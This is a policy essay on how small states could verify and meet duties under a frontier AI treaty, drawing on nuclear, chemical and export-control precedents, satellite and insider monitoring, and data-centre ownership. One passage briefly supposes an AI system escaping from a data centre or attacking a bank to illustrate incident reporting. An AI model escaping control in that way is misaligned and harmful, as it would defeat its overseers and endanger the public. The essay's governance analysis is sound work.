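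Even a verifier that knows exactly how a developer trained a model must separately find out what the model can do. The verifier has to be sure that the model it tests is the one in use and that the tests measure the right thing. Confidential computing could help confirm that the model is the same one. But Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluation is still young, so many important properties may remain impossible to verify.

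### Satellites, intelligence and insiders

Satellites can photograph a country's data centres without its permission. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite images can reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, mainly because of their cooling equipment. That is enough power for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings. In a small sample, one image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level, though intelligence agencies may do better.

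How much satellite images help depends on the treaty's limit. At the speed Scher and colleagues assumed, 1,000 H100 chips would need about three years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the lower end of Stauffacher's threshold, but only eleven days to reach 10²⁴, the limit in their own draft. Satellites could therefore support Stauffacher's narrow treaty much better than a strict one, though in either case the images do not show what is happening inside a building.

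Harack and colleagues call monitoring without the other side's cooperation "of limited use" for checking computations, although it can help show that a state failed to declare something. Intelligence agencies can learn more by intercepting communications or recruiting sources. Some governments do not need a treaty to give them this capability because they have spent decades building it, but most small states have not.

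Arms control treaties often protect such monitoring. Scher and colleagues borrow their wording from a US–Soviet treaty on missile defences, under which each party used its "national technical means", such as satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's. If an AI treaty gave every party this right, Tuvalu would hold it on the same terms as the United States but would have no satellites of its own to monitor with.

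People who work on AI can reveal things that instruments miss. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models, so a large project is hard to keep entirely secret. Verifiers could interview staff, and a treaty could require regular private meetings where employees could report violations. These methods need skilled interviewers and legal protection for those who speak, but very little equipment. They could start soon, but nobody knows how reliable they would be, because they depend on people's willingness to talk. They may also become less useful if AI systems take over more of the work that staff do now.

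Small states with no technology to offer might still contribute people to verification. Baker and colleagues mention that a national verification office could hire citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. A Chinese engineer might speak more freely to a Norwegian interviewer than to an American one, but the Norwegian would probably have to keep the answers secret from the Norwegian government.

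### A system designed for two countries

Scher and Thiergart write that readers could treat their report as an answer to how the United States and China would check each other's compliance with a bilateral agreement. Much of the other research also focuses on these two countries. An article in War on the Rocks, for example, models monitoring as a bargain between two states, but acknowledges that a real system would need the cooperation of others.

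The choice is understandable, since nearly all frontier developers are in those two countries, but it leaves out most of what a small state needs to know. A technically sound network tap may convince the United States that China is complying, but it gives a third country such as Lesotho no reason for confidence if Lesotho never learns the result.

In past arms control agreements, who verified compliance varied with the number of parties. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examines 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. The parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of the mechanisms in bilateral agreements, but in only 53 per cent of those in agreements with more members. In these larger agreements, bodies created by the treaty carried out 26 per cent of the mechanisms and outside bodies 21 per cent. A small state that wants an independent inspectorate for AI therefore has plenty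 of precedents.

*Who Watches?* recommends that governments begin with bilateral oversight of AI laboratories and prepare for an international inspectorate in the longer term. Starting bilaterally may be fastest, but it should worry small states, because once the United States and China have designed the equipment and agreed who may see the results, they may have little reason to reopen those decisions. Small states could reasonably ask at the outset for test results in a form that a future international body could use.

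### Three routes to the evidence

State A, the rich city-state, could try to monitor the leading powers itself. With satellite images, company filings and a few good analysts, it would find many of the largest data centres but learn little about what they were computing. Hiring more analysts would not give it the right to go inside. Even at home, specialist regulators may have no duty to monitor compliance. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted only nine dedicated AI regulators across twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China. It found that the rules do not name any of the nine, including the EU's AI Office, as having a duty to monitor a prohibition on AI.

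Several states could instead pool their money and staff. Suppose the full cost of employing one specialist is $250,000 a year. If forty states each paid that much, each would have access to an office of forty specialists. The office could start work without permission from the leading powers, because it could use the kinds of public evidence that Epoch AI uses, namely building permits, company documents and satellite images. It would need a treaty to inspect sites in person, because only the state being inspected can grant access.

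A third possibility is to rely on an ally. New Zealand, with just over five million people, gets far more intelligence than it could collect alone through the Five Eyes partnership with the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Baker and colleagues suggest that a state with weak intelligence services might trust the United States and China to check each other, because doing so is in each country's interest.

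Relying on an ally's intelligence is probably the cheapest route, and it draws on the best intelligence services. But the ally decides what to share and when. It is also unlikely to report its own violations, so a state that relies only on Washington will learn very little about American laboratories. Relying on the two powers' suspicion of each other also has a weakness, because if both were breaking the same rule, each might keep quiet about the other.

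### How much is an accusation worth?

In an example with invented numbers, a small state thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a leading power is violating the treaty. Its ally, a rival of that power, would detect a real violation 90 per cent of the time. When there is no violation, the ally would still report one 30 per cent of the time, either by mistake or because an accusation suits it. An independent body has the same detection rate but a false-alarm rate of only 5 per cent.

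In 1,000 such situations, 100 of them with a violation, the ally would report 90 of the violations and raise 270 false alarms in the other 900 situations. So 90 of its 360 accusations would be correct, or 25 per cent. The independent body would also report 90 violations but raise only 45 false alarms, so 90 of its 135 accusations would be correct, or about 67 per cent.

In general, if *p* is the chance of a violation before any report, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives the chance of a violation after an accusation as

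*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The table adds a third case, in which the state relies on its own modest monitoring. That monitoring would raise few false alarms but would miss most violations.

| | Own monitoring | Ally | Independent pooled body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 30% | 5% |
| Chance of a violation after an alarm | 31% | 25% | 67% |
| Chance of a violation after no alarm | 8.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |

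If the state's own analysts find nothing, the estimated chance of a violation falls only from 10 to 8.6 per cent, because they would probably have missed one anyway. If the ally makes no accusation, the chance falls to 1.6 per cent, because a rival that is eager to accuse and well equipped to detect violations would probably have spoken up. A small state might therefore learn more from its ally's silence than from its ally's accusations, as long as the ally has no reason to protect the other power.

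Independence is an advantage even with a lower detection rate. If the pooled body caught only half of all violations, its accusations would be right about 53 per cent of the time, twice as often as the ally's. But its silence would be less reassuring, because there would still be a 5.5 per cent chance of a violation.

If the ally and the body both reported a violation, and their errors were unrelated, the chance that one had occurred would rise to about 86 per cent. But their errors may well be related. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. If an AI body merely repeated an ally's tip, its report would add almost no evidence. A small state should therefore ask what the body had confirmed for itself.

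Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States claimed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Less than two weeks before the war, the IAEA told the UN Security Council that it had found no evidence of this and that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium were not authentic. Denmark, Estonia and Iceland were among the small states that supported the invasion. American investigators later found no active nuclear programme. The independent inspectors had been right, but governments did not have to follow their findings.

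### The test-ban network: evidence for everyone

The 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty has produced the best example of pooled verification, though it is still not in force. Its preparatory organisation in Vienna runs a worldwide network to detect nuclear explosions. The network's instruments pick up vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low sounds in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. About 300 of the planned 337 stations and laboratories are in operation, across 89 countries.

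The organisation employs roughly 300 people and spends about $130 million a year. That is far more than most small states could afford, but each pays only a share. A member charged at the UN's minimum rate of 0.001 per cent would owe around $1,300 a year. In return, every state that has signed the treaty can receive the same raw measurements and analysis from the organisation.

When North Korea tested a nuclear device in February 2013, member states received an initial automatic estimate of the explosion's time, place and strength in little more than an hour, before North Korea had announced the test. In April a station in Japan detected radioactive gas consistent with the test. North Korea has never signed the treaty, but its test could be detected without its consent because vibrations and gases cross borders.

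The measurements have to be interpreted by analysts. The network records tens of thousands of events a year, and nearly all are earthquakes. To tell an explosion from an earthquake, an analyst compares the signals at many stations, estimates the depth of the event and examines the pattern of the waves. A government without an analyst cannot make use of its right to the data. The Vienna organisation reduces the problem by publishing reviewed lists of events, but the treaty leaves the final judgment about any event to the member states.

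Many of them have therefore set up a national data centre, an office that receives and studies the measurements. Norway's is at NORSAR, a research foundation that has studied seismic signals since the late 1960s and has its own experts. In a poorer country, one or two people at the geological survey may do the work. The Vienna organisation gives these centres free software and training, and has supplied some with computers. The same data can help a country study earthquakes, which makes it easier to justify keeping the staff when there are no nuclear tests to detect.

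An AI treaty could copy this arrangement. State C's three digital officials already deal with cyberattacks, so they could use warnings about dangerous AI systems every week, not only when someone suspected a violation. But if only one of them were trained, the state would lose that expertise if that person took a better job. A regional office serving ten islands could keep its expertise when one person resigned.

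The network's data are harder to reproduce for AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms control has relied on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, while AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes in advance. A station in Norway can detect an explosion in Korea, but the closest equivalent for AI is satellite images of large data centres, which small states could share. Evidence about what the chips were computing would have to be collected inside the building, with the host country's consent.

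Even the independent test-ban network may not reliably detect very small nuclear explosions. Since 2019, American officials have suggested that Russia and China may have conducted such tests. The network has not confirmed this, but other governments can't rule the tests out on that basis. They also can't simply rely on the accusation, because the United States is an interested party.

### Nuclear inspections: a verdict without the evidence

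An AI inspectorate would look more like the IAEA. The agency's inspectors compare a country's nuclear records with what they find on site, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images among their other tools. The agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities (Alva Myrdal Centre, 2026). It has a little under 300 inspectors, backed by several hundred analysts, technicians and other staff. Its regular budget for verification is more than €150 million a year, and some members also make voluntary contributions.

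Small states get good value for their money, because none of them could run such a service alone. But they do not receive the evidence. The agency's standard inspection agreement requires it to protect commercial and industrial secrets and bars it from passing on what it learns to other governments. The main exception is that its Board of Governors can receive specific information the Board needs to do its job. The agency gives the public an annual statement of its conclusions about groups of countries, and summaries of some of the figures.

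Most governments accept this because they would not admit inspectors who might hand industrial secrets to a competitor. Some details could also help a country build a bomb. When the agency suspects a serious problem, it can send the Board a much fuller report. Its reports on Iran have regularly reached the press within hours, so other governments have often learned more than the formal rules alone would have allowed, although they cannot count on leaks.

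The IAEA is a weaker precedent for checking the leading powers. As nuclear-weapon states, the United States and China open only some of their civilian facilities to the agency, and they do so voluntarily. An AI inspectorate with full access to both countries would therefore go well beyond the agency's present role.

Chemical weapons inspectors have come closer to this. The Alva Myrdal Centre estimates that about 100 international staff at their organisation enforce the convention. Inspectors monitored the United States as it destroyed its declared stockpile, which it finished doing in 2023. But the United States had already decided to give up those weapons. It has not decided to give up its most advanced AI systems, so it may be less willing to let foreigners inspect them.

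### What would an AI inspectorate be allowed to tell its members?

Secrecy would probably be stricter in AI than in either precedent. A developer's main assets are its model, training methods and data, and a leak could let a competitor copy work that had cost billions of dollars. Armed forces will also use some of the same data centres and will not want other countries to know what runs there or where the weak points are. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, only the United States and China would be sure of receiving all the inspection data.

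Some restriction is justified because State C may not be able to protect a secret file from foreign hackers. But secrecy can also hide a failed inspection or a bargain between the two leading powers. They could cite a legitimate concern about model theft to withhold findings that would only embarrass them.

The privacy tools that Harack and colleagues propose could reduce this conflict. If a test releases only "pass" or "fail", the treaty body can send the result to 193 governments with much less danger, because the result doesn't reveal the model. Harack and colleagues also suggest that several neutral data centres in different jurisdictions could provide independent checks, which would make it harder for either power to control all the results.

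If inspectors report only a "pass", a small state must still take a lot on trust. The test may have been too easy or covered only half the data centres. A useful report would specify what rule the inspectors tested, how much of the country's declared computing power they covered, how often the test misses a violation or raises a false alarm, and who approved it. None of this would require disclosing a model. An official could use the error rates to do the calculation above with real figures.

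Someone on the small states' side would also need to examine the testing method. Forty governments could jointly appoint a few specialists for this instead of each finding its own. These specialists would have permission to see the confidential details and would tell all forty governments whether the published result was sound. They would have to keep the details secret, and the governments would have to trust them, but trusting them is easier than trusting the country under inspection.

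### What can a small state do with a finding?

Baker and colleagues separate detecting a violation from responding to it, because a treaty can go unenforced even if every violation is detected. The IAEA likewise can report a country to the UN Security Council but cannot punish anyone. If an AI inspectorate reported the United States or China in the same way, the accused country could veto any sanctions.

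Detection achieved little even against North Korea, which has no veto in the Security Council. The test-ban network detected all six of the country's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, and the Council responded with increasingly severe sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons.

A small state has less leverage over a state that breaches the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party specially affected by a serious breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the state responsible. If State C did this, it might stop sharing its annual report with the United States, but that would probably have little effect. State B could do more because foreign companies want its electricity and land. Larger groups of states could restrict trade or refuse to renew the treaty, but each member would have to accept some of the losses.

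How far a government goes should depend on the quality of its evidence. Suppose a false public accusation would harm a small state as much as a correct one would help it. The state should then accuse only if it thinks a violation is more than 50 per cent likely. In the earlier example, the independent body's report would meet that test, while the ally's report would justify only a private request for an explanation. Baker and colleagues propose a similar sequence for unclear findings, with questions first, then a closer investigation, before anyone imposes a penalty.

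Sometimes a small state cannot get a response even when nobody disputes the facts. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to pursue disarmament. It did not need inspections to establish that these states had nuclear weapons. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction, so the cases against the other six, including the United States and China, never went ahead. In 2016 the Court dismissed the remaining three because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them.

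A state can act on some findings without the violator's cooperation. If a treaty body reported that a developer had released a system that could attack hospital networks, a health ministry could disconnect vulnerable equipment and warn its staff without first persuading Washington that the report was right. The ministry would need the report within hours, in language that a hospital technician could act on.

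## What happens when a small state cannot carry out its own duties?

A warning can reach a hospital within hours only if the government of the state where the incident began reports it promptly. That could be a small state, for example if an AI system escaped from a data centre in State B or attacked a bank in State C. A frontier AI treaty would probably make reporting a legal duty, along with other duties that apply even to states without AI companies.

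The draft treaties would impose demanding duties on every party. Miotti's draft would require each party to regulate anyone who develops a system using more than 10²¹ operations, which a single H100 chip could perform in weeks. Each party would also have to protect whistleblowers, join a hotline between national leaders, and open a similar channel for developers. The draft does not reduce these duties for small or poor countries. Scher and colleagues would likewise require every party to halt and report any forbidden training run it discovered.

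### What would the duties cost?

A party would first have to pass a law, since officials cannot demand a company's records without one. Officials would then have to register large holdings of chips. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, three servers with eight H100 chips each would count if they were in the same building, so the register might have to include a university or a weather office. Customs officers would have to control chips leaving the country and chips in transit through its port. Foreign inspectors would need visas, guides and a right to enter private premises. The state would also need someone on duty at all hours to report incidents.

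The table gives invented estimates of the full-time staff each state would need in the first year.

| Duty | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a law | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Register large chip holdings | 3 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Control exports and transit | 15 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Admit inspectors | 2 | 6 | 0.1 |
| Report incidents at any hour | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 27 | 19 | 6.7 |

State A, the rich city-state, would spend most of its effort on its port and trading companies, and could afford to hire people for this. State B would be busy with inspectors because so many would visit its data centres. State C has almost nothing to register or inspect, but would still need more than twice as many digital officials as the three it has.

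Most of State C's burden comes from the incident desk. A week has 168 hours, so staffing the desk around the clock takes at least four people working 40 hours each, plus a fifth to cover holidays and illness. A country of fifty million would need the same five people, so the desk is a heavier burden for State C because it is small.

### Why do states break treaties?

The American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that governments usually mean to keep their treaties. A government has normally helped shape a treaty, or at least decided that joining was in its interest, and reconsidering every commitment whenever one became inconvenient would waste a lot of effort. They usually attribute violations to unclear wording, a lack of capacity, or the time needed to put a promise into practice. Capacity matters most when a treaty aims to change private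 conduct. A government can stop its own army from testing a bomb by giving an order, but it needs laws, inspectors and data to change what thousands of companies do.

The Chayeses therefore recommend clearer rules, open reporting, ways to settle disputes, and technical or financial help. They are sceptical of sanctions because they are costly to impose and governments seldom apply them consistently.

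The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that states mostly comply with treaties, but thought this was because most treaties require little. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Governments will comply perfectly with a treaty that requires only what they had already planned, but the treaty will have no effect. As a treaty becomes deeper, states gain more by cheating, so it takes a larger penalty to deter them.

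Suppose a breach brings a penalty of 5 and the treaty body detects 80 per cent of breaches. The expected penalty is then 4, and a government that considers only its costs will comply if doing so costs less than 4. Compliance would cost State C 10, because its officials would have to abandon other work. It would also cost State B 10, because State B would lose the fees from a secret training project. Both states therefore break the treaty, and the treaty body might not be able to tell from a list of late reports that their reasons differ.

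Downs and his co-authors would raise the penalty. Any penalty above 12.5 makes the expected penalty greater than 10, so State B would give up its secret customer. State C might comply too, but only by letting its tax website or its defences against hackers lapse, and if it has too few people to do the work, a higher penalty would not help. The Chayeses would instead lend State C an engineer who takes on 7 of the 10 units of work. That leaves State C with 3 units, so it complies under the original penalty. The engineer would make no difference to State B, because it would still lose fees worth 10 by complying.

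The risk that governments will pretend to need help is a reason to provide it as staff and equipment rather than money where possible. A government that already has enough capacity gains little from an extra engineer, but it would still benefit from extra money.

### The IAEA's small quantities protocol

Most countries have no nuclear industry, and in 1974 the IAEA standardised a simplified arrangement for them, the small quantities protocol. *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols* (Mayhew and Pirnavskaia, 2022) explains that a state qualified if it had no nuclear material in a facility and its total holdings were below certain limits, such as ten tonnes for natural uranium.

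The 1974 text suspended most of a state's reporting duties and all inspections. It also suspended the state's initial report of its nuclear material, so the agency could not check whether the state qualified for the exemption. The agency accepted a state's claim that it qualified unless other information cast doubt on it.

In 2005 the agency's Board of Governors decided that this was a weakness in the inspection system and narrowed the exemption. A state with the revised protocol must submit an initial report and allow inspections. It must also notify the agency when it decides to build a nuclear facility, and the exemption then ends.

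Each state with an existing protocol had to accept the revision before it applied. In April 2022, nearly seventeen years later, 26 of the 96 states with working protocols still had the old text. The IAEA counted 15 at the end of 2024, and its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) gives 13 out of 99 for June 2025. An Egyptian news site's summary of the agency's annual report gives 11 for the end of 2025.

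Accepting the new text requires only a signed letter, usually from the head of state or foreign minister. The state's initial report is then due within about a month of the change taking effect. But somebody in the government has to know that the letter is needed and get several ministries to agree to it. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia call this person a "safeguards champion", and they note that at the end of 2021 a quarter of the states with protocols had not named a contact for the agency. The Chayeses' account fits these cases well, since few of these governments could have gained much from the old text, and many probably kept it because nobody was responsible for replacing it.

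Other delays reflect weak administration more than small size. Somalia, which has well over ten million people, joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 but brought the required inspection agreement into force only in 2026. For much of that time, it had no working national government.

The agency has offered help with the change, but it no longer draws any conclusion about whether states that still have the old text are using their nuclear material peacefully. In a statement to the agency's board in June 2026, the EU (2026) urged these states to update or give up their protocols, and Australia made the same request in *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026). The number of states with the old text fell by 15 between April 2022 and the end of 2025. Because states received help and pressure at the same time, the decline doesn't show which of them worked.

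Downs and his co-authors could fairly object that this was an easy test. A country with no uranium gives up nothing by declaring that it has none, so its compliance is weak evidence about whether State B would turn away a paying customer.

Saudi Arabia, the state with the most at stake, was neither small nor poor. It has more than thirty million people and plans for nuclear power, but according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024), it still had the old protocol in 2023, when its energy minister announced that the country would give it up. It did so the next year. The exemption depended on how much nuclear material a country had, and the old text let a country keep the exemption while preparing to exceed the limit.

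An AI treaty could avoid the mistake of 1974 by keeping a few duties in force for every state. State C could submit a one-page declaration that it has no large chip clusters, let inspectors check this, and notify the treaty body before approving a large data centre. Until then, it would have very few other duties.

### Resolution 1540: the same duties for 193 states

In April 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 required all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. It calls for laws, secure storage, border checks, and controls on exports, transit and trans-shipment. Like the Council's other binding decisions, it needed no ratification. It is probably the existing regime closest to the duties in the table above, and it gives no general exemption to countries with few dangerous materials.

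The Council asked for a first report within six months. Two years later, 129 states had submitted one. Most of the 62 that had not were in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific. By the Council's review in 2022, 185 of 193 states had reported. The Chayeses would expect this slow improvement, since governments needed time and advice.

But a government can file a report without enforcing any controls. The committee that oversees the resolution compares each country's laws with a list of several hundred items, and a country can submit a few pages that leave most of them unanswered. The count of missing reports also combines very different cases. North Korea has never submitted a report, though a government that can build nuclear weapons could presumably write one. It is counted in the same way as a poor country whose foreign ministry has a handful of lawyers.

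States may ask the committee for assistance, and it passes their requests to governments and organisations that have offered to help. The committee has no large fund of its own, so a request may go unanswered. A good request also has to specify which laws, training or equipment the country lacks. Writing one requires much of the knowledge the country is asking for, so State C might need help to write its request.

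The resolution offers little evidence about enforcement, because the Council has never imposed sanctions on a state merely for failing to report. Downs and his co-authors would expect governments that stand to gain from weak controls to keep those controls weak under such a system, however complete the reporting becomes.

### Are small states the weak points?

A government may fail to control its exports because it lacks staff. The leading powers might also worry that a small state would deliberately leave exports uncontrolled in return for payment.

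Shipping is the usual example. A ship is subject to the laws of the country where it is registered, and an open registry accepts ships whose owners are based elsewhere. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands have about ten million people between them but register nearly half of the world's merchant fleet by carrying capacity. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag. In 1999, however, the tribunal that hears disputes under the convention ruled in the case of the tanker *Saiga* that the lack of this link did not entitle other states to refuse to recognise a ship's nationality.

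The political economist Ronen Palan analyses this kind of business in *Tax Havens and the Commercialization of State Sovereignty* (2002). A sovereign state has the right to write its own laws, and it can earn money by letting foreigners register there under laws that suit them. This right costs a small state nothing, and the income matters more to it than to a large state. A fee that would be negligible in Germany's budget might pay for several schools in State C. In AI, a government could sell company registrations that help chip buyers hide who will receive the chips, or promise not to ask what a data centre is computing.

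Open registries can be well run. The Marshall Islands, with about 40,000 people, has a private company in Virginia run its registry, and port inspectors in Europe and Canada have rated its fleet among the better ones for years. Those inspectors can also detain a dangerous ship whatever flag it flies, so enforcement does not depend entirely on the state that registered the ship.

The evidence on smuggled AI chips is mixed, and much of it is accusation. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about where servers would end up. Singapore's home affairs minister said that the servers might contain Nvidia chips and had gone on to Malaysia, but that he did not know whether that was their final destination. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected with the US server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with diverting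 servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The charges do not prove that the accused did what prosecutors claim, or that any government in the region helped them.

Alan Hao Hsu, who ran a company in Texas, pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025. American prosecutors said that he and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The central company in the case was in the United States, which has far more customs officers and investigators than any small state.

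Sales figures can make a small state look more suspicious than it is. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia attributed about 18 per cent of its revenue to Singapore, but said that goods shipped there accounted for less than 2 per cent. Many customers used Singapore offices for invoicing. A treaty body that looked only at invoices would badly overestimate how many chips were in the country.

Singapore's government also pointed out that it has no duty to enforce another country's unilateral export rules. Those rules can change quickly. Hsu's case involved H200 chips, which Chinese buyers can now get under an American licence. A treaty could give State A a clear duty of its own, but its customs officers would need prompt notice whenever the list of controlled chips changed.

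Small states can reply that larger countries create the demand. American companies sell the chips and Chinese buyers want them, just as shipowners in Greece, Japan and China choose to register their ships abroad. Palan's history supports this reply, tracing tax havens to the difficulty industrial countries had applying separate national laws to companies that worked across borders. Switzerland and the American state of Delaware offered foreign businesses favourable terms long before most of today's island havens did.

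The reply is right about where the demand comes from. That does not excuse a government that knowingly profits from a breach, but it does affect who should do the work of preventing smuggling. If only State A tightened its controls, smugglers could move to another port, so a treaty should also require the seller to check where its chips are some months after delivery. Nvidia and the large server makers have far more staff for this than State C has in its whole government.

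### Lighter duties, more time, money or a shared office

Treaties can adjust a party's duties to its circumstances or capacity, an approach called differentiated obligations. The table shows four versions of this approach applied to State C, which would need 6.7 staff in the first year if it had the same duties as every other party.

| Arrangement | State C's own staff in the first year | Main risk |
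|---|---|---|
| Lighter duties | 2 | The state outgrows its exemption unnoticed |
| Phased duties | 0, but 6.7 when the duties begin | The deadline keeps moving |
| Paid assistance | 2.7, with donors supplying the other 4 | Money or trained staff disappear |
| Regional body | 2.2 | One failure affects every member |

In the table, lighter duties mean that State C can limit incident reporting to office hours, which would need about 0.3 of an official instead of 5. In the regional version, ten islands share one incident desk, so each supplies the equivalent of half an official.

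Lighter duties should depend on what a country could do with its chips and electricity. Population is a poor guide because State B, with fewer than ten million people, would receive the same exemption as State C and become an attractive place to hide a large training run. The IAEA already varies its inspections more sensibly for many countries. It estimates how long a state would need to obtain material for a weapon by each route, and it pays most attention to the shorter routes and the more sensitive materials. The agency describes this as a way to "differentiate between States without discrimination". A treaty body could similarly estimate how soon each state could carry out a forbidden training run, which might be several years for State C and a few weeks for State B.

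Phasing in duties helps if a state uses the extra time to prepare. The World Trade Organization gave its poorest members until 2006 to apply most of its rules on intellectual property. It has since extended that deadline three times, most recently to 2034. The extensions may well be justified for those countries, but a similar delay in applying AI rules could span several generations of frontier systems.

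The WTO's later agreement on customs procedures lets a developing country list the duties it cannot carry out without assistance, and those duties do not bind it until it has acquired the capacity. This protects State C from penalties for a shortage it cannot fix alone, though a government that disliked a duty could be slow to acquire the capacity for it. The Montreal Protocol also gives developing countries both extra time and money.

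Paid assistance often reaches only a few countries at a time. In 2020 the IAEA launched COMPASS, a programme that builds up national offices for nuclear accounting and inspections, and had completed the first regular cycle by November 2026, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The cycle that began in 2024 had four countries, each with more than ten million people: Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana. Starting where there is more nuclear activity to oversee makes sense, but State C could wait a long time for its turn under a similar AI programme. A treaty could suspend penalties while a request for help was pending.

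Pacific island states already delegate some monitoring to a regional body, the Pacific Islands Forum Fisheries Agency in Solomon Islands, which tracks fishing vessels by satellite. Several of its members are responsible for enormous areas of ocean. The agency can tell a government where a boat is, but national officers still have to make an arrest and a national court has to hear the case. A shared AI office could likewise answer calls at night and check declarations for ten island states, while each government kept the power to shut down a server. If the office missed an incident, all ten states could be in breach at once, so the treaty would have to settle in advance who was responsible.

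State C would do best to file its short declaration and admit inspectors from the first day, rely on a regional desk for incidents, and have an outside fund pay its share. It would still need about two officials in the first year, and about one after its parliament had passed the law.

An offer of help would also give the treaty body some evidence about why a state had failed to meet its duties. If State C missed two reports, the body could send an engineer to help for a fortnight before considering any penalty. A government that lacked staff would probably welcome the help. If State C refused it and its power station had just begun supplying an unmarked warehouse, the treaty body would have good reason to ask for an inspection.

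## Does hosting data centres give a small state control?

State B's police can enter the foreign-owned data centres in its territory, and its grid operator can cut off their power. But an American company may run the machines from abroad, for customers whose names State B does not know, on chips that State B could not replace without the US government's approval.

### Where the compute is and who runs it

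*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2024) uses the websites of six large cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, to map where customers could rent AI chips. It counts cloud regions, which are clusters of linked data centres in one area. In October 2023 the companies had 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of them, in 30 countries, offered the Nvidia chips most relevant to AI. China had 27 of those 101 regions and the United States had 22. Of the 30 countries, only Ireland, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland had fewer than ten million people at the time.

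Fifteen places outside the two leading powers, including Ireland, Israel and Singapore, had chips good enough for training. The study calls them the "Compute North". Switzerland was in the "Compute South", where older chips could run finished systems but were poorly suited to training new ones. Most countries, including nearly all the poor ones, had neither kind of chip and were in a "Compute Desert". The study could not count the chips in each region, because companies keep those numbers secret. It also left out private clusters and Google's own chips.

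ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the same researchers later counted 225 regions run by nine providers and found AI chips in 132 of them. These were in 33 countries, 24 of which could train AI systems. When the researchers also considered whether a country's own companies ran the data centres, only the United States, China and a few European countries qualified as sovereign.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries, excluding the United States. American companies operated only 18 per cent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 per cent of total investment and 56 per cent of investment in AI projects. Confirmed domestic operators accounted for 11 per cent of total investment and Chinese companies for 5 per cent. The remaining 36 per cent had no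 identified operator, so the true domestic share could be much higher. The data end in the third quarter of 2024.

International law lets a state regulate everything on its territory and its own companies abroad. About 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies run 48 per cent of the rest, the United States has a legal claim over roughly 76 per cent of the world's capacity. Richardson and colleagues call this an initial estimate because it uses spending as a proxy for computing power.

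Figures from 2026 cover the construction of data centres better than their ownership. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June, Nvidia had led or supported the building of "AI factories", its name for data centres designed for AI, in 25 countries. *A chip deadline and a war* (EnterpriseAM, 2026) reports that the Middle East has about 1 gigawatt of data centre capacity and another 2.2 gigawatts under construction.

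### Four kinds of control

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) judges a country's position by the compute on its territory, the nationality of the data centres' owners, and the nationality of the chip suppliers. Who controls the models also matters for a frontier AI agreement.

| Control over | What it allows | Who has it in State B |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Granting permits, supplying power, taxing, inspecting, shutting down | State B |
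| The operating company | Choosing customers, keeping records, switching services off | An American firm, under American law |
| Chip supply | Approving, refusing or attaching conditions to new chips | Nvidia and the US government |
| Models | Deciding what to train or run, and seeing the results | The firm's customers, mostly abroad |

A host state with only the first kind of control can be harmed because of what those with the other kinds do. In 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guards struck an Amazon data centre in Bahrain, a country of about 1.6 million people, and claimed that the data centre had provided intelligence to the American military. Bahrain probably had no way to check what the servers were doing.

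### What Ireland can do with its territory

Ireland has about 5.4 million people, and in 2024 data centres used 22 per cent of its metered electricity. The state now controls data centres mainly through access to the grid. In 2021 the energy regulator told the grid operator to consider whether the network could support each new data centre, and the operator largely stopped offering connections around Dublin. In 2024 a local council refused Google permission for another data centre there, partly because the grid lacked capacity. The regulator eased the restrictions at the end of 2025, on condition that new data centres provide enough generation or storage to match their demand.

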